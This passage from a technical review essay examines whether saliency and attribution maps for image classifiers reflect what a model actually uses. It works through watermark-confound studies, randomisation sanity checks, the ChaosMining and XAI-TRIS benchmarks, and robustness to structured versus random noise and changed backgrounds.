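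Even so, the maps are a poor way to identify a confound. LRP-αβ separated the two kinds of training best. If its scores are roughly normally distributed, a random watermarked picture scored under class-linked training would beat a second one scored under balanced training about three times in four. Chance alone would give one in two. In practice, an engineer usually has only one model and nothing to compare its score with.

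### What the models did with the watermark

The argument depends on the three kinds of model having learned different things about the watermark, and the table shows that they did. It gives the models' AUROC for telling dogs from cats as a percentage, so chance is 50.

| Training pictures | Tested on class-linked | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
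| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The class-linked models relied heavily on the watermark, since their score fell by 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the class. The balanced models did about equally well on all three kinds of test picture, so they had learned to classify pictures despite the watermark.

A correct map of the balanced models might still mark the watermark. The watermark is translucent and partly covers some of the animals, so its pixels over plain background can act as suppressors. Anyone who thinks an explanation should show what a model uses would expect a map to mark those pixels.

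The watermark also affected the models trained without it. Their score fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half of the test pictures had a watermark, and to 84.7 when most of the dog pictures had one. The second drop suggests that the watermark tended to push these models towards "cat", although the size of the drop varied a lot between models. A map that marks the watermark as important is therefore partly right about these models too.

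All three kinds of model therefore had some reason to respond to the watermark. It was evidence for the class-linked models, noise to subtract for the balanced models, and an unfamiliar disturbance for the models trained without watermarks. The watermark affected the accuracy of the class-linked models most, but the models trained without watermarks had higher scores with every method. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the amount of importance a map assigns to a feature is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it.

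Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the contributions by taking absolute values before averaging. With signs kept, the watermark should count as evidence for "dog" in a class-linked model, while its positive and negative contributions should roughly cancel in a balanced one. For integrated gradients, the difference between the signed totals for the two copies of a picture is exactly the watermark's effect on the output. Clark and colleagues could have compared this effect with the importance for each picture, but they don't report doing so.

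### Brightness or visibility

The watermark brightened the pixels it covered and added sharp edges. To separate the two effects, Clark and colleagues repeated the study with an inverted colour code, where 0 is the brightest value and 1 is the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and newly trained models were about as accurate as before.

The attribution methods gave different results for these pictures. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present, which suggests that they respond to edges. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the area less, even for class-linked models. Integrated gradients did too, except for models trained without watermarks, where the watermark made no visible difference.

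A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and a weight of w, and its score is weight times value, or 0.9w. Coding the same pixel by its darkness gives it a value of 0.1. A model with the weight −w and a suitable constant gives the same answer for every picture, but the pixel's score is now −0.1w, a ninth of its previous size. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero has the same problem, because inverting the code changes the baseline from black to white, so a white pixel no longer differs from it.

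For these three methods, "prominence" is therefore slightly misleading. The watermark stands out just as much under either code, and an edge filter gives it the same score, but the size of the numbers changed. Many image networks receive pixel values shifted to average zero, so that zero means mid-grey and both very dark and very bright areas can get high scores. Clark and colleagues used values from 0 to 1, so brightness may have a different effect in networks that use zero-centred values.

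In their second study, they changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. They coded each picture by hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-linked version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Models trained on the class-linked version relied on lightness even more than the earlier models had relied on the watermark, and their AUROC fell from 96.8 to 64.3 on balanced pictures.

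Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of training. The class link can't explain this, because dark and bright pictures were equally common and equally informative. But a method that multiplies by the pixel's value would be expected to behave this way, so the result is better evidence about those methods than about visual prominence in general.

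Deconvolution was the exception. It gave lightness extra importance in both dark and bright pictures when the models were class-linked and showed no noticeable difference otherwise, which is how a method should behave if it reflects what a model has learned.

Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network in each study and left every method at its default settings. They also acknowledge that the methods may have given the cats and dogs as much importance as the watermark, or more. They recommend rechecking earlier successes in which the right answer also stood out, such as lesions in brain scans. The same concern applies to benchmarks that insert bright artificial lesions, including their own group's.

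### Other tests of whether maps depend on the model

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) provide independent evidence for the claim about prominence. They trained some networks to rely on a small text tag, for example on X-rays of hands, and checked that others ignored it. A network counted as ignoring the tag if adding it moved fewer than 10% of images into the class the tag stood for. They then scored how closely each explanation map matched an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0.

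Across four attribution methods and three data sets, the maps scored 0.47 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.41 to 0.81 for networks that ignored it. Gradient saliency maps of dog breed pictures scored higher for the networks that ignored the tag. When the clue was a blurred background, the maps did not reliably show that networks relied on it. The maps tended to mark a conspicuous feature even when the network ignored it, and to miss an inconspicuous one that the network used.

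*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* reports more mixed evidence. The study assigned labels to bird photographs at random and then added a clue, such as a watermark, to one class, so a network could succeed only by using the clue. SHAP gave more importance to watermarks in larger type, as the prominence hypothesis predicts. But the importance it gave them also rose as a network learned to use them, and fell when the birds became informative about the label. The other methods showed no consistent trend with visibility, and most didn't track the network's reliance on the clue either.

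A more drastic test is to erase what the model has learned and see whether the map changes. The standard version, which Sarpong and Commey describe, dates from 2018 and replaces a network's weights with random values, often one layer at a time. Deconvolution failed this test, although it performed best in the lightness study.

Researchers still use the test, and some methods still do badly on it. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that detects diseases in apple leaves. One of the methods tested was SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. Its maps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals after the classifier and the last block of features were randomised. The correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were randomised too. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the maps from LIME and a version of SHAP kept a structural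 similarity of about 0.86 even with every layer randomised. Both methods score groups of neighbouring pixels, and the outlines of those groups come from the image, not the model.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that failing this test doesn't always mean that a method ignores the model. If only the upper layers are random, the lower ones still respond strongly to some parts of the image and weakly to others, and the strong responses usually dominate the output. For example, if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, their theorem implies that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit with random weights. So an accurate map should still mark many of the same places.

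Binder and colleagues also show that passing the test does not guarantee quality. A map of pure random noise passes easily, because it does not resemble the map from before randomisation. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map, not to rank methods.

The result of a randomisation test can also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps before and after randomisation had a similarity of 0.963 by one common measure, but their top-ranked tenths of patches overlapped hardly more than expected by chance. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed one version of the test that reduces the influence of noise and another that doesn't compare maps for similarity.

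Part of this criticism also applies to the watermark study. Its networks were all fully trained, but they learned from the same cat and dog images, so their early layers probably came to detect similar edges. A bright, sharp watermark would activate those detectors in every network, including one whose later layers cancelled the effect. The maps could then look similar because the networks did share these early responses. Binder and colleagues add that absolute scores make maps look more alike than signed scores do, which is also a concern for the watermark scores.

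Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to *Feature salience*. The design of *Hide and Seek* (2026), which tests concept-based explanations, would suit a follow-up. It adds a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of 10 points, and trains a separate classifier at each step. If every test image had the same block, its prominence would stay constant while the models' reliance on it grew, so any rise in the importance that explanations gave it would have to come from what the models had learned.

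## Why the two sets of experiments disagree

In both *ChaosMining* and XAI-TRIS, most networks did at least as well with a structured distractor as with random noise. XAI-TRIS understates the advantage of structured distractors, because Clark and colleagues mostly used fainter shapes on smoothed backgrounds than on random noise. For each task and background, they tried 20 values of α, the shape's mixing weight, to find one at which the networks classified at least 80% of test images correctly.

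| Task | α, white noise | α, smoothed noise | Accuracy, white noise | Accuracy, smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 | 0.02 | 88–90% | 99.9–100% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 0.04 | 86–100% | 89–98.5% |
| Moving shapes | 0.575 | 0.375 | 89–100% | 99.5–100% |
| XOR | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.9–100% | 100% |

For the linear task, the accuracy formula for the best filter shows how much the noise's structure helped. With α at 0.03, no classifier could exceed about 92% on white noise, and the models came close to that. With α at 0.02, the shape is fainter and the limit on white noise would be about 82%. The models reached at least 99.9% on smoothed noise at that α, so they must have used the correlations between pixels.

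The difference in α is largest in the multiplicative task, where the shape changes the strength of the noise. White noise varies so much from pixel to pixel that a slight change in its strength is hard to detect, but the same change leaves an edge on a smooth background. This probably explains why an α 16 times smaller was enough on the smooth background.

The benchmarks disagree about explanations. With structured distractors, attribution maps mostly got better in *ChaosMining* and worse in XAI-TRIS.

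### Overlap

Overlap is probably the most important difference. The smoothed surroundings of a shape in XAI-TRIS can act as suppressors, while the separate distractors in *ChaosMining* can't. Shi and colleagues define all features in their problem as independent of each other, although the pixels of a flower photograph aren't independent.

Overlap can therefore explain why maps got worse in XAI-TRIS, but not why they got better in *ChaosMining*, since an ideal model would ignore static and flowers equally well. That improvement must come from the networks' imperfections, the attribution methods or the design of the test.

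### Signal strength and noise power

The fainter shapes in XAI-TRIS could alone have lowered the explanation scores. In the moving-shapes task, the shape covers only 64 of 4,096 pixels. Clark and colleagues scaled the shapes and backgrounds to the same total power before mixing them, which makes such a small shape very bright. Ignoring the slight blur at its edges, the shape was about 11 standard deviations brighter than the average background in white noise, but only about 5 in smoothed noise. If explanation maps mark whatever stands out, this difference could shift importance to the background. False-positive attribution rose most clearly in this task.

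Clark and colleagues suggest instead fixing the signal-to-noise ratio across all tasks and backgrounds. The XOR task already uses the same α for white and smoothed noise, so it offers a fairer comparison, but they don't single it out when they discuss the two kinds of noise.

A faint signal is a less convincing explanation for the linear task. The best filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹a, so halving the signal a scales all the weights equally and leaves the proportions of a gradient map unchanged. Gjølbye and colleagues also kept the signal strength fixed and still found worse maps with smoothed noise, so faintness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

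*ChaosMining* has the opposite weakness. The object is equally strong against both backgrounds, because it replaces part of the image, but the backgrounds may differ in power. The main text gives the static a variance of 1, while the appendix gives it a variance of 0.33 and clips its values to between −1 and 1, which leaves about 0.28. Shi and colleagues don't mention matching the static's variance to that of the flower photographs. If the static was stronger, flowers would have been easier to ignore for a reason unrelated to their structure. Anyone could check this by measuring the published images.

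For sound, they scaled every channel to the range from −1 to 1. This doesn't equalise power either, since a recording with one loud call and long quiet stretches can have the same peak as static but much less power.

### Scoring

The two benchmarks also measure different properties of a map. The *ChaosMining* score depends only on where the 1,024 highest-scoring pixels are, while importance mass in XAI-TRIS depends on the whole map. Suppose a map of a 224-by-224 image gives every pixel of a centred object a score of 10 and every other pixel a score of 1. Its *ChaosMining* score would be about 0.89, the same as if the background pixels scored 0. But only 17% of the importance would fall on the object, because there are 48 times as many background pixels. Suppressors could well produce weak importance spread over the background, which would reduce the XAI-TRIS score much more than the *ChaosMining*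 score.

A few strong stray pixels have the opposite effect. If 1,023 of the top pixels were inside a centred object and the last one was in a corner of the image, the box around them would be 128 × 128 pixels and would score only 0.06. This may explain an odd result for the transformer ViT-B/16. With a centred object, its score for gradient saliency rose from 0.085 on static to 0.671 on flowers, although its accuracy rose only from 48% to 52.5%. A 110 × 110 pixel box around the object would score 0.085, and a few misplaced clusters are enough to make a box that large, so the low score on static doesn't necessarily mean that most of the importance was in the wrong place.

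Shi and colleagues blurred the maps first, which removes many stray pixels. Their blur reduces the peak of an isolated pixel by a factor of about 226, but a cluster tens of pixels wide keeps most of its height. If maps of static backgrounds tend to have isolated specks and maps of flower backgrounds tend to have clusters along the petals, the blur helps static more, so it is unlikely to have caused the advantage of flowers.

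The results for sound also suggest that the box score doesn't explain all of the improvement. The sound experiments used a score close to importance mass, and that score rose for 14 of the 16 combinations of network and method when animal calls replaced static. For DeepLIFT on the LSTM, it rose from 0.59 to 0.77.

The fixed grid of patches helped feature ablation when the object was centred but lowered its scores when the object moved. ResNet-50's ablation score on flowers fell from 0.86 to 0.42, while its accuracy fell by less than 3 points and its gradient saliency score fell only from 0.76 to 0.68. The grid can account for the size of this drop, because a method that always picked the single patch with the most overlap would average about 0.41 for objects at random positions. The four convolutional networks that learned the task scored between 0.38 and 0.42, so ablation did about as well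 as it could with this grid.

### Why maps mark separate distractors

A network can classify accurately without using a separate distractor, but maps often highlight one. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) found a cause unrelated to subtracting noise. Each image in their BlockMNIST data has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with diagonal lines, whatever the class. The digit is on top in half of the images.

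Shah and colleagues' ResNet-18 and fully connected network both classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged. Gradient saliency nevertheless marked both blocks. When the researchers trained new networks on images that always had the digit on top, saliency marked only the digit.

They call this feature leakage, meaning that the map of one image marks places where the signal appears in other images. For example, suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five always gives the right answer. The gradient of that sum is 1 for each of the first five numbers, so it doesn't show which one held the signal in this input. It is zero for the last five, which never hold the signal.

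Shah and colleagues proved that the same can happen in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, even with a little noise. At least one classifier that separates the two classes by the widest possible margin has an equally large gradient on every block where the signal could appear, and zero gradient elsewhere. Networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved this way in their experiments.

Integrated gradients, LRP, SmoothGrad, occlusion of small patches and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients at every layer) all marked the uninformative block, as gradient saliency did. Networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to their inputs mostly didn't have this problem, though LRP still marked the block for a ResNet-18.

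Feature leakage may also have affected *ChaosMining*. The table shows the overlap scores for gradient saliency on the four convolutional networks that learned the task.

| Network | Centred, static | Centred, flowers | Moving, static | Moving, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
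| ResNet-50 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Flowers improved the maps of all four networks when the object was centred, but clearly improved only GoogLeNet's when the object moved. A network trained on centred objects can learn to ignore the border, whereas one trained on moving objects must detect them anywhere, and petals may activate its detectors more than static does. Even convolutional networks can depend on position. Those that Shah and colleagues trained with the digit on top were right only about 55% of the time when it was at the bottom.

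The benchmarks therefore disagree less than they first appear to. In *ChaosMining*, gradient saliency scored little or no better with structured noise than with random noise when the object moved, and in XAI-TRIS, moving shapes produced the clearest rise in false positives. The exceptions are DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, whose scores rose by 0.12 to 0.41 on these four networks even with moving objects.

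Finding an object is also easier than ranking its pixels. Shah and colleagues tested gradient saliency on photographs from CIFAR-10, the source of the objects in *ChaosMining*. They trained new networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients, then on only those with the smallest. When they kept less than about 40% of the pixels, the networks trained on the smallest-gradient pixels predicted better. Good box scores for saliency are therefore weak evidence about which parts of an object a network uses.

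*Discriminative Feature Attributions* tested two harder cases, again with distractors mostly outside the signal. In the first, a digit appeared at a random place on a coloured background, along with smaller digits and patches of noise. The score was the overlap between the digit's pixels and an equal number of pixels that the method ranked highest. Gradient saliency scored 0.12. The best standard method, FullGrad, which also uses gradients from inside the network, scored 0.39.

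In the second case, noise was the signal rather than the distractor. It was a barely visible patch on chest X-rays of healthy patients, and the rest of each X-ray was the distractor. The network relied entirely on the patch, since its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when the patch appeared on X-rays of patients with pneumonia instead. Gradient saliency scored only 0.02 and FullGrad 0.53. Evidently, even an accurate network can have very poor maps when the distractor is structured and separate from the signal. But neither case included a comparison with a random background, and the patch was faint and in a different place each time, so the distractor's structure may not be the cause.

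### Grid tests

Some of the importance that maps assign to separate distractors may be accurate. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a 2-by-2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They applied each method to the network's score for one class and measured the share of positive importance that fell on the photograph of that class. Spreading importance evenly would give a share of 0.25. They computed 2,000 maps for each method.

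Gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, did badly at the level of pixels. They were almost as likely to place positive importance outside the right photograph as inside it. Rao and colleagues then changed the network so that each photograph passed through it separately and only one could affect the score being explained. With this change, the same methods became nearly perfect.

That near-perfect result was guaranteed, because the gradient of a score is exactly zero for pixels that can't affect it. But it raises the possibility that the stray importance in the ordinary grids reflected a real influence of the other photographs. For example, if a grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one may raise the score of the other. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are hard to tell from mistakes by the method there. The networks had also been trained on single photographs,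 so they had not been trained to ignore neighbouring ones, whereas the networks in *ChaosMining* were trained on images with irrelevant surroundings.

The disconnected grids did expose errors in other methods. Rao and colleagues put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner, where it couldn't affect the score. Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients, marked both photographs. RISE hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. Its maps were noisy because pixels outside the correct photograph share credit with pixels inside it whenever the same mask leaves both visible.

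Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same trends in deeper networks. They also tested LRP, which did best overall, though its results depended heavily on the settings. They found that blurring a map can greatly improve its score. On VGG19, heavily blurred integrated gradients outperformed Grad-CAM. Blurring the product of gradient and pixel value also helped on VGG19, but not on networks with batch normalisation, a step that re-centres the values between layers. The rankings of methods in *ChaosMining* may therefore depend partly on the blur and the choice of networks.

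### An experiment that would decide

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to independently vary the structure of the noise, whether it overlaps the signal, whether the object moves, and how strong the signal is. They would also need to give all backgrounds the same power.

The overlap is the hardest part to control. The researchers could add a shape to smoothed noise, as in XAI-TRIS, and for the separate condition take the noise underneath the shape from a different image. Both regions would keep their statistics, but the surrounding noise would carry no information about the noise on the shape. Both conditions could have the same grey border between the regions, so that the join doesn't reveal the shape's position. With a border 4 pixels wide, the nearest pixels on either side would still have a correlation of about 0.94 in the overlapping condition, so a network could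 still subtract the noise.

Several signal strengths are necessary because structured noise makes the overlapping task easier. A single strength would give different accuracies for the two kinds of noise, while adjusting the strength to equalise accuracy would repeat the problem in XAI-TRIS. The researchers should report both a box score and importance mass, without blurring. To check whether the network uses the areas that a map marks, they could also swap the surroundings between images and measure how much the output changes. Linear data would be a good starting point because the correct weights are known.

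The explanations make different predictions:

| Cause of worse maps | Scores should fall |
|---|---|
| Suppressors | With structured noise, but only if it overlaps the signal |
| Structure itself | With structured noise, whether it overlaps or not |
| Fainter signals | With weaker signals, whatever the noise |
| Feature leakage | When the object moves, even in white noise |

The separate condition would also test the *ChaosMining* result. At equal power, the flowers' advantage should remain if they helped because of their structure, but disappear if they helped only because they were weaker than the static.

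The overlapping and separate conditions are the same for white noise, so there would be five combinations: one for white noise and two each for smoothed noise and photographs. Two kinds of position and three signal strengths would bring the total to 30 data sets. Each network in XAI-TRIS took between 3 and 20 minutes to train, so training five networks on every data set would take at most about 50 hours on one graphics card of the same type. Computing the maps would take considerably longer.

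## Whether the filtering survives a change of noise

*ChaosMining* and XAI-TRIS both tested networks on the same kind of noise the networks were trained on. Outside a benchmark, the noise can change after training, for example when a hospital replaces a scanner, and a filter that works by subtracting noise may then subtract the wrong thing.

The two-feature example shows how much this can cost a linear model. With a noise variance of 1 in each feature, the best filter for a noise correlation of 0.8 is (1, −0.8), although only feature 1 holds the signal. If the correlation changes to c and the weights stay the same, the noise variance in the output is

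1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × c = 1.64 − 1.6c

The table compares this filter with the one for random noise, (1, 0), and with a filter fitted afresh to the new noise.

| New correlation | Filter (1, −0.8) | Filter (1, 0) | New filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95% | 84% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| 0 | 78% | 84% | 84% |
| −0.8 | 72% | 84% | 95% |

Subtracting feature 2 beats ignoring it only while the correlation stays above 0.4, half its original value. If the correlation disappears, as with the loose heart sensor, subtraction adds noise. If the correlation reverses, subtraction adds more of the noise already in feature 1. The new filter (1, 0.8) gets back to 95%, so the reversed noise is no harder to filter than the original.

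The filter (1, 0) stays at 84% because it uses a single feature. Filters that average over many features are more vulnerable to a change of noise. Averaging over 1,024 pixels cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to 1/32 of its single-pixel value, but if the noise in every pair of pixels had a correlation of just 0.1, the remaining standard deviation would be about ten times as large.

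A change in a separate distractor should do no harm, because the best filter gives it no weight.

### From one kind of noise to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues ran the best-known test on deep networks in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, with a different distortion for each network. One network learned from images with uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel. Another learned from images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The network trained on uniform noise beat human observers on images with that noise. But each network was close to the chance level of 6% on the other's noise, although the two kinds look similar to people.

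Training on more kinds of distortion hardly helped. Networks trained on eight distortions, with one of these two noises left out, reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the missing noise. A network trained on that noise reached more than 70%.

The linear model doesn't predict this failure. Both kinds of noise are independent from pixel to pixel, so there is no correlation to exploit, and a linear filter that averages over many pixels is affected mainly by the noise's variance. A deep network can also use the values of single pixels. For example, it could learn to discard pure black and white pixels, which wouldn't help against uniform noise. The images with uniform noise also had their contrast cut to 30%, which may explain part of the failure in one direction.

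Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got much better transfer. They started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued its training with noise in about half of the images. In two versions, a second network generated the noise and learned to make it as confusing as possible. One version kept the noise independent between pixels, and the other allowed correlations within 3-by-3 patches. The table shows accuracy on several corruptions, averaged over five strengths. (Speckle noise is random noise that grows with brightness, and impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper.)

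| Further training | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Defocus blur | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 24% | 39% | 33% | 46% |
| Speckle noise | 55% | 49% | 43% | 34% | 46% |
| Gaussian noise | 58% | 57% | 47% | 35% | 44% |
| Generated, independent | 65% | 64% | 47% | 36% | 44% |
| Generated, locally correlated | 65% | 64% | 44% | 39% | 44% |

Training on Gaussian noise more than doubled accuracy on impulse noise. It also raised average accuracy on corruptions other than noise from 42.3% to 47.1%, with almost no loss on clean images. Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 study used far stronger noise. They also found that starting from a trained network worked better than training from scratch.

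Performance on foggy images didn't improve, which is what the linear model would suggest, because fog varies slowly across an image and averaging over nearby pixels can't remove it. Fog also lowers the contrast, which may have contributed. Training with correlated noise improved performance on snow, which forms small clumps, but slightly lowered average performance across all corruptions other than noise.

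The network trained on correlated noise did just as well on Gaussian noise as the one trained on independent noise. This result seems to contradict the two-feature example, but the test is weak. The correlations extended over only three pixels, and the generator didn't have to use them. The correlated noise was also only about half as strong.

In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) compared white noise with structured noise more directly. They made the structured noise by scrambling photographs so that the smooth, large-scale variation remained but no objects were recognisable. They then mixed each kind of noise with photographs of objects and measured the share of signal needed for 50% accuracy, where lower is better.

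| | White noise | Structured noise |
|---|---|---|
| Eight standard networks (average) | 0.535 | 0.446 |
| 20 people (average) | 0.255 | 0.315 |

White noise was harder for the networks, while structured noise was harder for people. The result for networks surprised Jang and colleagues because averaging over nearby pixels should reduce white noise.

This may be because networks trained on photographs rely on edge detectors, which respond much more strongly to white noise than to smooth noise. For these networks, white noise would be like the row of the first table where the correlation disappears. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* raises the related possibility that standard networks are vulnerable to noise because they depend so much on fine texture.

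Jang and colleagues then trained one of the networks, VGG-19, on clean images and both kinds of noise. It did better than all 20 people on both kinds, and white noise was now easier for it than structured noise. Structured noise had therefore been easier before at least partly because of what the network had learned.

This is the opposite of the result in XAI-TRIS, where smoothed noise was easier than white noise for the networks trained on it. The signals may explain the difference. The XAI-TRIS shapes have sharp edges that stand out from a smooth background. Scrambled photographs vary on the same scales as the objects in ordinary photographs, so it is harder to remove the noise without removing some of the signal.

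One of their other results doesn't fit the linear model, in which a filter for two equally common classes never gets less accurate when noise is reduced. When they trained VGG-19 only on noisy images, it got worse on clean ones. Mixing clean images into the training prevented this.

Image reconstruction provides clearer support for the linear prediction. *Noisier2Inverse (2025)* trained networks to reconstruct scans of a walnut and a human heart from data with correlated noise. It trained each network on noise with one correlation length and tested it on other lengths as well. In most cases, a network did best at the length it had trained on. Some lengths being easier would not explain this, since every network should then have done best at the same one. The paper's own methods remained fairly stable when the correlations became longer, so a mismatch need not make reconstructions much worse.

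### New backgrounds

Changing the background of a photograph is a different test, because the original background often helps to identify the object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% by chance. These backgrounds are confounds, like the watermark in the pictures of cats and dogs, so changing them removes information that a network can use.

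Xiao and colleagues measured how much networks depended on the background by pasting each object onto a background from either its own class or a random class. Both versions had the same cut-and-paste flaws. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes, but only 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Neither the larger number of images nor the finer classes seemed to explain the difference.

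They also trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, which made the background a separate distractor. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets with the same objects but different backgrounds, including plain black. This fits the linear prediction for separate distractors. The network did worse than an ordinary one on the original photographs, where backgrounds are useful.

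The matching test on *ChaosMining* would be to train a network on flower backgrounds and test it on static. Nobody appears to have run it, though it would need no new images. A large drop in accuracy would show that the network hadn't really learned to ignore the border.

The RIVAL10 study came closer to this by adding random noise to either the object or its background. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, published in 2022, used about 5,000 test images from ten classes, with outlines of every object. They kept each pretrained network fixed, fitted a new final layer for the ten classes, and tested it at seven noise levels. Their measure of sensitivity to the object relative to the background is

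(a_b − a_o) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m))

where a_b is the accuracy with a noisy background, a_o is the accuracy with a noisy object, and m is the average of the two. For example, accuracies of 90% and 60% give 0.6. A negative value means that noise in the background does more damage.

Networks were usually more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, but the exceptions were common enough to surprise Moayeri and colleagues. As the noise increased, vision transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object, while ResNets changed little. Transformers may therefore be better at ignoring a badly corrupted background. Grad-CAM attribution maps didn't reveal these differences, because they overlapped with the objects to a similar degree for all the networks.

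### Large pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models learn from far more varied images, often with captions instead of class labels. *Escaping the SpuriVerse (2025)* points out that such models are not trained to predict one fixed set of labels, so a misleading link need not connect a background to a particular label. Recent tests still find that these models depend considerably on backgrounds, although their training might be expected to reduce that dependence.

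In November 2026, Bersch, Tran and Roig reported tests of 35 models in *How Far Is Too Far?*, including CLIP, which learned from captioned images. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs and pasted other objects into the empty scenes. The models were less accurate the less related the new object was to the original, with accuracy dropping 9 to 19 points from the most to the least related objects. The linear model doesn't explain this, because it accounts only for how pixels vary together, which doesn't obviously depend on how well an object suits a scene.

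Bersch and colleagues also put objects on plain black, plain white, or smooth noise with a spectrum like that of natural images. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs, with little difference between the three backgrounds. Structured noise behind an object was about as harmful as no background. Much of the loss probably came from the missing context, though cutting out the objects may have contributed. They didn't test white noise.

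In some of one vision transformer's errors, many patches gave the correct class but the final answer was wrong. A rule that sometimes switched to the model's second choice raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to develop the rule.

More training data appears to help. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias (2026)* measured accuracy on the group of images that each model found hardest, such as cars in surroundings that suggest the wrong type. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.41 with the amount of training data, even when both the background and nearby objects were misleading. Models trained on carefully selected data did up to 25% better than models trained on the same amount of unfiltered data.

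Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found a remedy that resembles the linear data model. CLIP and a newer model, SigLIP 2, represent a scene approximately as the sum of an object part and a background part. Zaazou and Thomas used synthetic images to learn representations that don't change with the background. With these, they exceeded 90% accuracy on the hardest group in a standard test of birds on land and water, even though every bird of a given type had the same kind of background in training.

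Backgrounds also affect models that answer questions about images. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), removing the backgrounds from pictures in counting tasks nearly doubled accuracy, raising it by 21 points. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that such models may report an absent object because its usual surroundings are present.

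Random noise seems to be a smaller problem for these models than it was for the networks of 2018. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about images. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 47 points on average. Strong shot noise, which is independent between pixels, lowered it by only 5 to 13 points, depending on the family of models. Mild glass blur, which displaces nearby pixels, lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and the strongest resampling lowered it by up to 34. But the benchmark didn't match the power of these distortions, so the figures can't show whether structure makes noise more harmful.

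Pretraining may also reduce the training needed to adapt a network to new noise. *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* found that further training on a few hundred noisy images could greatly improve a network's robustness. This adaptability is an advantage over a fixed linear filter only if someone knows that the noise has changed and can collect examples.

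No recent study appears to compare structured with random noise at equal power in large vision or multimodal models. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness (2026)* compares the two, but adds the noise inside a network instead of to its input. *Beyond Accuracy (2026)* has a more suitable design, but it tests models of brain recordings. It adds either white noise or pink noise, whose slow fluctuations are strongest, and scales both to the same power relative to the signal. The pink noise is correlated over time but independent between channels, so a model can't subtract one channel's noise from another's, as the heartbeat filter does. The paper acknowledges that real noise, which spreads across the scalp, might be more disruptive.

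## Whether explanations can be corrected for structured noise

Retraining a filter on new noise can restore its accuracy, but it doesn't make the filter easier to interpret. The best filter for correlated noise still gives weight to features that hold no signal, and most attribution methods highlight those features. Researchers have tried to correct this by changing the explanation, the data or the model.

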